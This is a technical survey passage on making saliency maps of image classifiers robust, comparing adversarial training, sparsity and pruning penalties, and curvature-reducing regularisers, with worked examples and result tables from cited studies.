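Alignment is largest when the map is proportional to the image. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the distance to the decision boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_2$ and the gradient is $w$, so robustness and alignment are equal.

A saliency map can resemble its image without being sparse, and which kind of map robustness favours again depends on the norm. For two linear classifiers evaluated at the image $x = (3, 4)$, the ℓ∞ distance from $x$ to each decision boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|_1$, where $w$ is that classifier's weight vector.

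| Map $w$ | ℓ2 distance to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3.57 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The classifier whose map copies the image is more robust to ℓ2 attacks, and the classifier with a one-pixel map is more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. A real classifier has to handle many images, but the example shows why results about alignment do not apply to sparsity.

For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues split each logit into $x \cdot \nabla f(x)$ and a remainder that comes from the network's constant terms. If the remainder is small and the map compares the predicted class with its nearest rival, alignment stays close to a linear estimate of robustness. They tested this relation on 16 MNIST networks and a series of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying robustness with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient rather than with adversarial training. The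 penalty worked, which suggests that the failure of direct penalties in Gong and colleagues' experiments was not inevitable.

Networks with higher median robustness had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the increase levelled off. Within a single network, MNIST images that were harder to attack had better-aligned maps, but ImageNet images showed no visible correlation between robustness and alignment. A clear-looking map therefore does not show that the prediction for that photograph is robust.

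Etmann and colleagues conjecture that their penalty makes ImageNet networks behave more like linear ones. This would also make saliency maps more stable, since a linear classifier's map never changes. As the penalty increased, the alignment term's share of an upper bound on robustness rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 on ImageNet, but the trend went the other way on MNIST. They did not measure how the maps responded to perturbations.

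### Equal adversarial loss, unequal stability

Theory and experiment both support the claim that adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks makes saliency maps sparser. There is no comparable support for the claim that it makes them more stable, and the two-pixel classifier shows why a proof would need further assumptions. On images whose first pixel is brighter, $f(x) = \max(2x_1, 2x_2)$ and $f(x) = 2x_1$ give the same score and the same map, (2, 0). An attacker can lower either score by at most 2ε, by reducing both pixels by ε, so the two classifiers have the same adversarial loss on every such image and for every budget. But the first classifier's map can still flip to (0, 2), when a perturbation makes the second pixel brighter, while the second classifier's map is constant.

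The ℓ1 penalty does not separate them either, since both gradients have a norm of 2. Even the smooth log-sum-exp version, whose map is much more stable than the maximum's, has a gradient norm of exactly 2 everywhere. The penalty limits the gradient's size, but stability depends on how fast the gradient changes direction.

Small gradients limit how far a map can change in absolute terms. If the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is at most $c$ at both images, the two maps differ by at most $2c$. Normalising the maps removes this protection. In the extreme case the gradient vanishes, as Gong and colleagues found when they adversarially trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. The network gave the same output for every image, so its maps were perfectly stable but useless because they were zero everywhere.

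In practice, adversarial training accounts for curvature better than the two-pixel example suggests, because a multi-step attack exploits any curvature that raises the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues accordingly list it among the methods that limit input curvature, though it takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. But because the attack targets the loss, it does not specifically search for the directions that change a saliency map fastest.

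*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* describes training on images perturbed to change the vanilla gradient, with a term in the objective that rewards consistent saliency maps. Giving that term more weight made the maps significantly more robust and had little effect on accuracy. This result and the advantage that Chen and colleagues found for their own objectives suggest that adversarial training alone does not make maps as stable as they could be. Most of the evidence that it stabilises maps against an attacker comes from the ℓ2 attack that Gong and colleagues ran on one architecture and ten classes.

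## The case for explicit sparsity penalties

Adversarial training makes saliency maps sparse only as a by-product, and at a high computational cost. A more direct approach adds a sparsity term $R$ to the loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda R$$

The penalty $R$ can be the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the ℓ1 norm of the activations, or a measure of how spread out the saliency map's scores are. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's strength. Pruning is a blunter method that deletes weights. Supporters expect sparsity to protect both the prediction and the explanation, but most of their evidence concerns only one of the two.

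### Fewer paths from pixel to prediction

In a ReLU network, a change to a pixel reaches the output along paths that pass through one unit in each layer. A path is open if all its units are active, and the vanilla gradient adds up the open paths:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{open paths from pixel } i} \;\; \prod_{\text{links on the path}} w$$

LeNet-300-100, a small network for handwritten digits, has two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, so 30,000 paths connect each pixel to each logit. A zero weight or an inactive unit closes every path that runs through it, which leaves a perturbation fewer ways to reach the logits. But fewer open paths don't guarantee a smaller derivative, because paths can cancel. If two open paths contribute +1 and −1 to the derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel, closing the second raises that derivative from 0 to 1.

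Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make the argument precise. They bound the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between the predicted class and a rival can shrink as the image changes. A smaller constant guarantees the prediction over a larger distance. If random pruning removes a share $\alpha_j$ of the weights in layer $j$, the expected constant satisfies

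$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Lipschitz constant}] \;\le\; c \, \big(1 - \eta(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{d-1})\big)$$

where $c$ depends on the unpruned weights and η rises with every $\alpha_j$. More sparsity therefore gives a tighter bound.

The improvement is tiny for any useful network. In their proof sketch, η is a lower limit on the probability that every unit in the last hidden layer is inactive. Suppose pruning removes 90% of the weights in LeNet-300-100 and half of the first hidden layer is inactive. By their formula, the guaranteed probability that a given unit in the next layer receives no input is $0.95^{300}$, about one in five million, and the same must happen to all 100 units. If it did, the network would give the same output for every image. The theorem is correct, but the evidence for pruning has to come from experiments. The bound, like the ℓ1 penalty implied by adversarial training,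 also limits only the size of the gradient, not how fast its direction changes.

Sparse coding applies the same idea to activations. It describes an image $x$ as a combination of a few patterns from a dictionary $D$, by finding the coefficients $a$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \|x - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

If the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, the solution moves each coefficient towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ in magnitude to zero. With λ = 0.1, raw coefficients of 1.00 and 0.08 become 0.90 and 0. A perturbation that raises the second raw coefficient to 0.09 leaves the solution unchanged, which is the protection supporters have in mind.

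A slightly larger perturbation shows the limits of this protection for maps. Raising the second coefficient by 0.03 takes it past the threshold, to 0.11, and its final value becomes 0.01. If the class score is the sum of the two final coefficients, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.91. But crossing the threshold, like crossing a ReLU boundary, changes the gradient from the first pattern alone to the sum of both, so the map turns by 45 degrees.

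*Regularization and Sparsity for Adversarial Robustness and Stable Attribution* (Schwartz, Alparslan and Kim, 2020) tests sparse regularisation on CIFAR-10 with several architectures, prediction attacks and attribution methods. It builds on sparse coding research, some of it by Kim. The abstract reports that sparse representations provide some protection and stability, but it names no penalties and gives no figures. The instability it describes is sensitivity to hyperparameters, so the result may not concern attribution attacks.

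### Pruned networks under prediction attacks

Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights by magnitude and retrained the network, until fewer than 1% of the weights were left. They measured robustness by accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and by the average ℓ2 distance to a successful perturbation. For linear classifiers, pruning improved accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, as expected from the duality between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms. It did not increase the average ℓ2 distance, which fell slightly after the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001 in a classifier that separated ones from sevens.

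Deeper networks did better by both measures. This held for two networks on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10 (with 14 and 32 layers), until pruning went too far. An ℓ1 penalty on the activations had a similar effect on MNIST. In the table, the first row for each network shows the results of ordinary training. The attack takes a single step with a budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 pixel scale.

| Network | Inactive units | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ℓ2 distance |
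|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 98% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Robustness rises and then falls below its starting point, while accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changes, so a developer who checks only that accuracy would miss the loss of robustness. Guo and colleagues also tested two heavily compressed networks from earlier work by two of them, and both were easier to attack than the originals by the ℓ2 measure. A LeNet-5 with 99% of its weights removed had an average ℓ2 distance of 1.74, compared with 2.72 for the original.

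The gains are also small compared with those from adversarial training. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) reports that an adversarially trained network with two convolutional layers, like LeNet-5, kept 92% accuracy on MNIST against a 100-step attack with perturbations of up to 0.3. The best sparse LeNet-5 kept 77% against a much weaker attack.

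Other researchers disagreed about whether pruning helps. Guo and colleagues mention two experimental studies from the same year with opposite conclusions, and *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) still describes the opinions as seemingly contradictory. It proposes initialising a large network with a pruned network's weights, and finds that this can make the large network more robust than adversarial training from scratch. Since the final network is large, good starting weights may matter more here than sparsity itself.

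Several defences based on sparse activations, including k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations in a layer, failed when other researchers tested them with stronger attacks. Such a defence can look stronger than it is if it masks gradients, making them useless to an attacker's search without removing the weakness. Guo and colleagues describe stochastic activation pruning, which drops activations at random, as masking gradients in this way. Masking is especially bad for saliency maps, because a gradient that misleads an attacker can also mislead someone who reads it as an explanation.

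### Sparse weights without sparse maps

None of these experiments included saliency maps. Chalasani and colleagues compared an ℓ1 penalty on the weights with adversarial training, using the Gini index of integrated gradients. The table shows each method's gain in Gini index over ordinary training and its loss of accuracy.

| Data | Gini gain, ℓ1 penalty | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss, ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy loss, adversarial |
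|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.008 | 0.06 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.081 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Mushrooms | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Spam emails | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

These figures come from the final version of the paper. An earlier version gave adversarial gains of 0.07 for mushrooms and 0.12 for spam, and listed the Fashion-MNIST budget as 0.3 instead of 0.1. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the same in both.

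Adversarial training and the sparsity penalty increased sparsity by nearly the same amount on the two tabular datasets, which used logistic regression. On images, with convolutional networks, the gain from adversarial training was about 4 to 15 times as large. Chalasani and colleagues also varied the strength of both methods, and adversarial training always gave sparser maps for the same accuracy, so a stronger penalty would not have closed the gap. The ranking was the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with DeepSHAP, an attribution method related to DeepLIFT.

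The near-tie in logistic regression is unsurprising because both methods penalise the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and a pixel affects the output only through its own weight, so a zero weight removes its influence. For deep networks, Chalasani and colleagues state that the sparsity of the weights is not directly linked to the sparsity of the saliency map.

Counting paths shows why pruning weights need not make a saliency map sparse. If random pruning removes 90% of the weights in each layer of LeNet-300-100, a three-link path survives with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. On average, about 30 of the 30,000 paths between a pixel and a logit remain, so almost every pixel still influences the output and the map can stay dense. The average falls well below one path per pixel, to 0.03, only when pruning reaches about 99%. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, networks pruned this heavily had already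 lost robustness. Real pruning is not random, but the calculation shows how sparse the weights can be before the map must become sparse too.

Weight decay did no better in Lunk and colleagues' experiments.

### Pruning and saliency maps since 2025

Recent pruning studies have mainly examined whether maps become clearer. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) pruned 10% to 20% of the weights from networks that classify American and German traffic signs. Pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01, while pruning before training left it unchanged or lowered it, by as much as 0.25 for one method on the American signs. They still judged the pruned networks' maps clearer by eye, and on the American signs the pruned networks lost accuracy faster when the highest-scoring pixels were removed. This suggests that their maps are more faithful, unless the pruned networks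 are just less robust to missing pixels.

Adversarial training did not help there either. With a budget of 0.01, it raised the index by up to 0.03 on the German signs but lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American ones. Adversarial training therefore does not always make maps sparser, at least for small images and small budgets.

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports a better result for pruning. In a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, moderate pruning of whole structures, such as filters, made maps sparser and more faithful. The effect of pruning on map sparsity therefore seems to depend on the method, the amount and the data.

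There is little recent work on whether pruning makes maps more stable under attack. Suwal and colleagues argue that it should, because a simpler network has smaller gradients, but they measured sparsity and faithfulness only. Another meaning of stability appears in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), which compares the maps of pruned medical-imaging networks with those of the original network. The overlap between the highlighted regions depended mainly on how the weights to remove were chosen:

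- Random pruning destroyed the overlap quickly.
- Removing the smallest weights caused a collapse at high sparsity.
- GraSP, which uses gradients to choose the weights, changed the maps at once but then kept them fairly steady as sparsity increased.

Pruning can even change a saliency map without changing the prediction. Suwal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, who removed the units that seemed least important without retraining the network. The network's predictions stayed the same, but its explanations could collapse. Someone who compresses a network before deployment should therefore check its maps as well as its accuracy.

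### Concentrating one map and flattening another

If sparse weights do not reliably give sparse maps, the obvious alternative is to penalise the map itself. Gong and colleagues had no success with direct penalties on the gradient, but Sarkar and colleagues combined a penalty on the map with adversarial training. They had found that maps were easier to attack when the true class's scores were spread across the image, and when pixels also scored highly for a wrong class.

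Their contrastive regulariser uses two maps of the same perturbed image. Let $u$ be the integrated gradients for the true class and $v$ those for the most likely wrong class. A softmax over the pixels turns the maps into distributions $P_u$ and $P_v$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \text{KL}(U \,\|\, P_v) - \text{KL}(U \,\|\, P_u)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Minimising the penalty therefore flattens the rival class's map and concentrates the true class's. For example, with four pixels, a flat map has a divergence of 0 from uniform, and the map (2, 0, 0, 0) has one of 0.45.

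The divergence depends on the size of the scores as well as their sparsity. Doubling the map to (4, 0, 0, 0) raises the divergence to 1.67 but leaves the Gini index unchanged, so a network can also lower the penalty by making the true class's scores larger. The penalty may also have little effect on training. Sarkar and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the softmax probability, so the scores in a map cannot add up to more than 1. If no scores are negative, the divergence for a 784-pixel MNIST image stays below 0.001 even when one pixel has the entire total. It can be much larger only if large positive and negative scores cancel.

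A second regulariser limits how the map changes. Let $A_i$ be the original score of pixel $i$ and $\Delta_i$ its change after the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{change}} = \sum_{\text{opposite signs}} |\Delta_i| \; + \sum_{\text{same sign}} |A_i \Delta_i|$$

A pixel with a score of 0.4 adds 0.1 to the penalty if it loses 0.1, but only 0.04 if it gains 0.1, because the gain reinforces its original role. A pixel with a score of 0.05 that gains 0.1 adds 0.005. Sarkar and colleagues compute $\Delta$ as the integrated gradients between the two images and treat this as equal to the difference between the images' saliency maps. The two-pixel classifier shows that these quantities can differ by a factor of a hundred.

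The full objective adds both terms to the loss on the perturbed image $x'$:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda \big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{change}} \big), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The search for $x'$ maximises the loss plus the ℓ1 norm of the loss's integrated gradients between $x$ and $x'$, so it attacks the prediction and the map together. Sarkar and colleagues then tested the networks with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. The table gives the median top-k intersection for integrated gradients.

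| Data | Standard training | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 8.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | 46.6% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 81.0% |
| German traffic signs | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.0% | 77.2% |

Compared with standard training, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on flowers, 5.4 on Fashion-MNIST and about 1 on each of the other two datasets. Adversarial training by itself lowered accuracy by about as much, so it accounts for almost all of the drop. Accuracy under prediction attacks was about 10 points higher than with adversarial training on flowers (51.5% against 41.9%), but 1 to 3 points lower on the other three datasets. A larger network reached a top-k intersection of 95.5% on flowers, compared with 80.8% for adversarial training.

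Sarkar and colleagues also trained networks with only one regulariser, which helps separate the effect of concentrating the map from the effect of limiting its change.

| Data | Contrastive only | Change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 68.0% | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.8% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| MNIST | 76.6% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

Adding the contrastive term to the change term raised the intersection by 1 to 3 points. The contrastive term alone did almost as well as the change term, which is a point in favour of sparsity. But every network in this table was trained on images from the same combined attack, and none was trained on them without a regulariser, so the attack may account for much of the improvement. It is also unclear whether the contrastive term made the maps sparser, because there is no sparsity score for them.

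Sarkar and colleagues checked the quality of the maps by comparing them with those of a standard network and by asking ten people which map was truest to the object. Their maps came first in both tests, tying with those of Chen and colleagues in the human vote on Fashion-MNIST, but neither test measures faithfulness.

### Perturbing only the unimportant pixels

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *SCAAT*, made maps sparser by restricting where the training attack can act. For each image, the method works as follows:

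1. Compute the vanilla gradient map and select the share $q$ of pixels with the lowest absolute scores.
2. Search for a perturbation δ of those pixels, within the budget, that changes the network's output probabilities as much as possible.
3. Train the network to classify the original image correctly and to keep its output steady under δ.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, D\big(f(x + \delta), f(x)\big)$$

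where $D$ is a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. After a warm-up period, the method adjusts $q$ for each image. If the perturbation changes the prediction to a wrong class, $q$ goes down, and otherwise it goes up. An image that is mostly background therefore ends up with a larger share of perturbed pixels.

To first order, perturbing the selected pixels can change a score by at most ε times the sum of their absolute derivatives. Training pushes those derivatives towards zero and leaves the large ones alone. In the six-pixel map (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0), setting the lowest three scores to zero raises the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.60. Thresholding would produce the same map, but training also makes the network less sensitive to those pixels.

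With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues raised the Gini index from 0.455 to 0.601, while accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. Training took 2.5 times as long as usual. A single-step search cut training time to 1.4 times the usual and still gave an index of 0.578. On pathology images, the network classified slightly better than after standard training.

The reported gains in faithfulness are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues measure how much the prediction score drops when the highest-scoring regions are replaced, and divide this by the drop when the lowest-scoring regions are replaced. On ImageNet, this ratio rose from 3.8 to 321. But the drop for the lowest-scoring regions shrank from 0.085 to 0.001, which implies that the drop for the highest-scoring regions barely changed, from about 0.33 to 0.31. By the same calculation, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10. The whole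 improvement therefore comes from the low-scoring pixels, which the method trains the network to ignore.

Xu and colleagues' main results include no prediction attacks or attribution attacks, and the design gives little reason to expect strong protection against either. An attacker can change the high-scoring pixels, which training does not cover and which account for 85% of the total score in the six-pixel map. Changing the pixels that training does cover can also alter the map. In the two-pixel classifier $f(x) = \max(2x_1, 2x_2)$, the second pixel has a score of zero at (0.51, 0.50). Raising that pixel's value by 0.02 increases the output only from 1.02 to 1.04, so the training penalty is small, but the map flips from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

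## The case for smoother gradients

Xu and colleagues' penalty misses this flip because it limits how far the output moves, whereas the map depends on how fast the gradient turns. Advocates of smoother gradients therefore set sparsity aside and try to lower input curvature. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020), give the reason as a bound. To first order, for perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most $r$,

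$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; r \, \max_i |\xi_i|$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the input Hessian. The largest of them, ignoring signs, measures how fast the gradient changes in the worst direction. Sparsity does not appear in the bound. A sparse map and a dense one have the same guarantee if the largest eigenvalue is the same.

### Softplus in place of ReLU

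Training with softplus instead of ReLU removes the kinks at which a gradient can jump. The bounds for a single unit and for a whole network are both proportional to β, so a smaller β should give steadier maps. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the maps before and after a random perturbation were more strongly correlated for networks with a small β. Weight decay and a penalty on the size of the Hessian also made the maps steadier.

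The result for weight decay suggests that stability and sparsity have different causes. Lunk and colleagues found that increasing weight decay barely changed the sparsity of the maps. However, the stability and sparsity experiments used different networks, and the stability result covers only random perturbations.

In deep networks, softplus causes a problem because it turns an input of 0 into $\log 2 / \beta$, where ReLU gives 0, and the excess grows from layer to layer. A chain of $n$ softplus functions turns 0 into $\log(n+1)/\beta$, which is 3.9 for 50 layers and β = 1. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a centred softplus, which corrects for this offset. The paper also makes β a learned parameter and penalises large values of it.

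Lowering β is useful only up to a point, because the centred function approaches the straight line $t/2$ as β approaches 0. A network built from straight lines is a linear classifier, which cannot separate classes that need a curved boundary.

### Penalising the change in attributions

Chen and colleagues kept the activation functions and changed the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ L(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\text{IG}(x, x')\|_1 \Big]$$

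As before, $\text{IG}(x, x')$ is the integrated gradients of the loss between an image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$. A second version of the objective also includes the loss at $x'$, which combines the penalty with adversarial training.

Their opening example is a photograph of a windflower, which they attacked with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. After the attack, the top-1,000 intersection was 0.1% with an ordinarily trained network, 58.8% with the penalty alone and 60.1% with the combined version. Kendall's τ was 0.26, 0.67 and 0.70 respectively. These differences are larger than the average for the flower photographs.

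On those photographs, the penalty alone gave more stable maps than adversarial training, but its accuracy under prediction attacks was only 24%, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The combined version did better than adversarial training on both measures, and its accuracy on unperturbed images was 82%, about 4 points below the ordinary network's.

The penalty does not measure curvature directly and, like adversarial training, does not distinguish the two-pixel classifiers $\max(2x_1, 2x_2)$ and $2x_1$ when the first pixel is brighter. With an ℓ2 budget and the integral approximated by its first point, a squared version of the penalty becomes the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, a much older penalty that takes far less computation.

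The main drawback of the full objective is the amount of computation it needs. Searching for $x'$ requires differentiating integrated gradients, which involves second derivatives at several points on the line. The optimisation was also incomplete. When training stopped on MNIST, the loss was about 1, but the norm in the penalty was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method needs better optimisation techniques or network architectures.

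### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

Wang and colleagues avoid the inner search with an objective they call smooth surface regularisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \big[ L(x) + \beta s \max_i \xi_i \big]$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the softplus parameter, and $s$ is a constant that brings the penalty to the same scale as the loss. The eigenvalues are those of the loss's input Hessian. For a ReLU network, they use a closed formula for that matrix:

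$$\tilde{H} = W \big( \text{diag}(p) - p p^\top \big) W^\top$$

The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits, and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. For CIFAR-10, the full matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but it shares its nonzero eigenvalues with a 10 × 10 matrix that has one row per class, so the penalty is practical to compute.

The formula treats the logits as linear, so all of its curvature comes from the softmax. It omits the boundaries where hidden units switch on or off. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is

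$$p_1 p_2 \, \|\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2\|_2^2$$

The penalty is then a squared ℓ2 penalty on a gradient, weighted by how uncertain the network's prediction is. The weight is 0.25 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. If the penalty affects the kinks, it does so indirectly.

The supplement to *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* compares the paper's method with others on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using a 20-layer ResNet. The maps are vanilla gradients multiplied by the input. The table gives the cosine distance between the maps before and after an attack, summed over budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. Lower is better, and the score would be 3 if the two maps were perpendicular at every budget.

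| Training | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy | Top-k attack | Attack towards a chosen map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not given | not given | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Smooth surface regularisation | 0.18 | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 0.24 | 82.9% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Chen and colleagues, penalty alone | 0.44 | 49.5% | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Chen and colleagues' penalty gave by far the most stable maps, but it took more than twice as long as smooth surface regularisation. The network trained with it classified only half of its training images correctly. Training was also sensitive to the initial weights, and the table shows the best of several attempts. Increasing the strength of smooth surface regularisation from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy from 81% to 62% after 25 epochs and did not reliably make the maps more stable.

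The comparison is unfair to adversarial training, which had an ℓ2 budget of only 0.25 on the 0–255 scale. That is less than one step of a single colour value. The same supplement contains a second-order expansion that explains why the budget matters. For an ℓ2 budget of $r$, an attacker can raise the loss by at most about

$$r \, \|\nabla L\|_2 + \frac{r^2}{2} \max_i |\xi_i|$$

The weight on curvature shrinks with the square of the budget. Wang and colleagues also attacked a publicly available ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. It scored 0.31 under the top-k attack, compared with 0.93 for a standard ResNet-50, a larger relative improvement than smooth surface regularisation achieved on CIFAR-10.

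### Why a small Hessian is not enough

Joo, Jeong and colleagues, in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023), point out that a penalty on the Hessian can fall without making the displayed saliency map more robust, because software normalises the map before displaying it. For example, dividing all the weights and any constant terms in a network's last layer by 10 would greatly reduce a penalty on the logits' Hessian. The predicted classes and the normalised maps would stay the same, so an attribution attack would work exactly as well as before.

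They therefore measure the angle between two gradients. For a perturbation of small length ε in any direction, they prove that

$$\frac{1 - \cos\big(\nabla f(x), \nabla f(x + \delta)\big)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon \, \|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_F + O(\varepsilon^2)}{\|\nabla f(x + \delta)\|_2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. What matters is the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient. A method that shrinks both by the same factor leaves the bound where it was, which is a problem for any defence that works mainly by making gradients smaller.

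Their objective adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$L(x) + \mathbb{E}_\delta \Big[ \lambda_{\cos} \, \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\nabla f(x), \nabla f(x+\delta))\big) + \lambda_2 \, \|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \Big]$$

The cosine term aligns the directions of nearby gradients. With that term alone, a gradient could keep its direction while shrinking to almost nothing at the edge of the training region, then reverse just beyond it. The ℓ2 term discourages such large changes in length. Each training step samples one random perturbation δ per image instead of searching for the worst case.

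Joo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All networks, including those without a penalty, used softplus with β = 3. The table shows the cosine similarity of vanilla gradient maps under random pixel changes of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The insertion score after an attack is the average probability of the correct class as pixels appear on a blank image in the order the attacked map ranks them.

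| Data | Penalty | Accuracy | Similarity under noise | Insertion score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.0% | 0.72 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian | 93.3% | 0.86 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 only | 93.3% | 0.91 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 and cosine | 93.0% | 0.93 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | None | 79.0% | 0.79 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Hessian | 78.9% | 0.83 | 33.6 |
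| ImageNet, 100 classes | ℓ2 only | 78.0% | 0.91 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ℓ2 and cosine | 78.0% | 0.94 | 37.0 |

The combined penalty came first in every comparison, but the ℓ2 term alone provided more than 80% of the gain in similarity on both datasets. The theoretical objection to the ℓ2 term is valid, but the loophole had little effect in these networks. The comparison is also slightly biased towards the combined penalty, because it has two strengths to tune and Joo and colleagues chose the settings with the highest similarity under noise.

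Stability under noise improved more than stability under attack. On the ImageNet subset, the attack lowered the insertion score by 10.0 points without a penalty and by 8.2 points with the combined penalty. On CIFAR-10, the combined penalty halved the drop from 9.1 to 4.5 points.

On the ImageNet subset, training took about five times as long as usual, compared with 14 times for the Hessian penalty. When the cosine term was too strong, the map highlighted edges whatever the image contained. Such maps had very high similarity under noise and low insertion scores, so they were stable but unfaithful.

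### Lower curvature from a larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training already contains a control for input curvature. This is the learning rate η, the size of the steps that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes when it updates a network's weights. Their argument has three steps:

1. Large steps cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum. If the loss for one weight θ is $a\theta^2/2$, each update multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta a$, and the weight shrinks towards the minimum only if $a < 2/\eta$. For SGD on a squared-error loss, earlier work gives a similar limit, $\text{tr}(G_\theta) \le 2/\eta$, where $G_\theta$ is the main part of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights.
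2. A network whose outputs react weakly to changes in its weights also reacts weakly to changes in its pixels, because each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. On average, the squared gradient with respect to the pixels, times a factor $c$, is no larger than the squared gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Together, these limits keep the expected largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian below about $2/(\eta c)$.

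Their ResNet-50 experiments used a baseline learning rate of 0.005 and a larger rate of 0.5. If each rate stayed constant during training, the larger one would lower the limit in step 1 from 400 to 4.

According to Proposition 1, the larger of two learning rates gives lower input curvature on average. The result requires training to be close to convergence, in a stable regime and at a constant learning rate. The loss must have second derivatives with respect to both weights and pixels, and $c$ must not fall as the learning rate rises. The factor $c$ compares the size of each layer's activations with the size of its weights and with how strongly the activations react to the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the assumption about $c$ on a three-layer network for MNIST, where $c$ rose with the learning rate. In the same network, maps became more stable well before convergence. The result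 need not hold for optimisers that adapt their step sizes, and the main experiments used a decaying learning rate rather than a constant one.

The proof has a gap, because lowering the upper limit on curvature does not guarantee lower curvature. The actual curvature is the limit minus some slack, and Mehrpanah and colleagues state that the slack also shrinks as the learning rate rises. The conclusion follows only if the limit falls by more than the slack does.

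Joo and colleagues' objection also applies to the proposition. Like Wang and colleagues' formula, it approximates input curvature by leaving out the second derivatives of the logits. For a squared-error loss and a single output, the largest eigenvalue of this approximation is the squared length of the gradient. The experiments measure only changes in the map's direction, so the proposition gives a reason to try larger learning rates but does not fully explain the results.

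### Seven ways to train the same network

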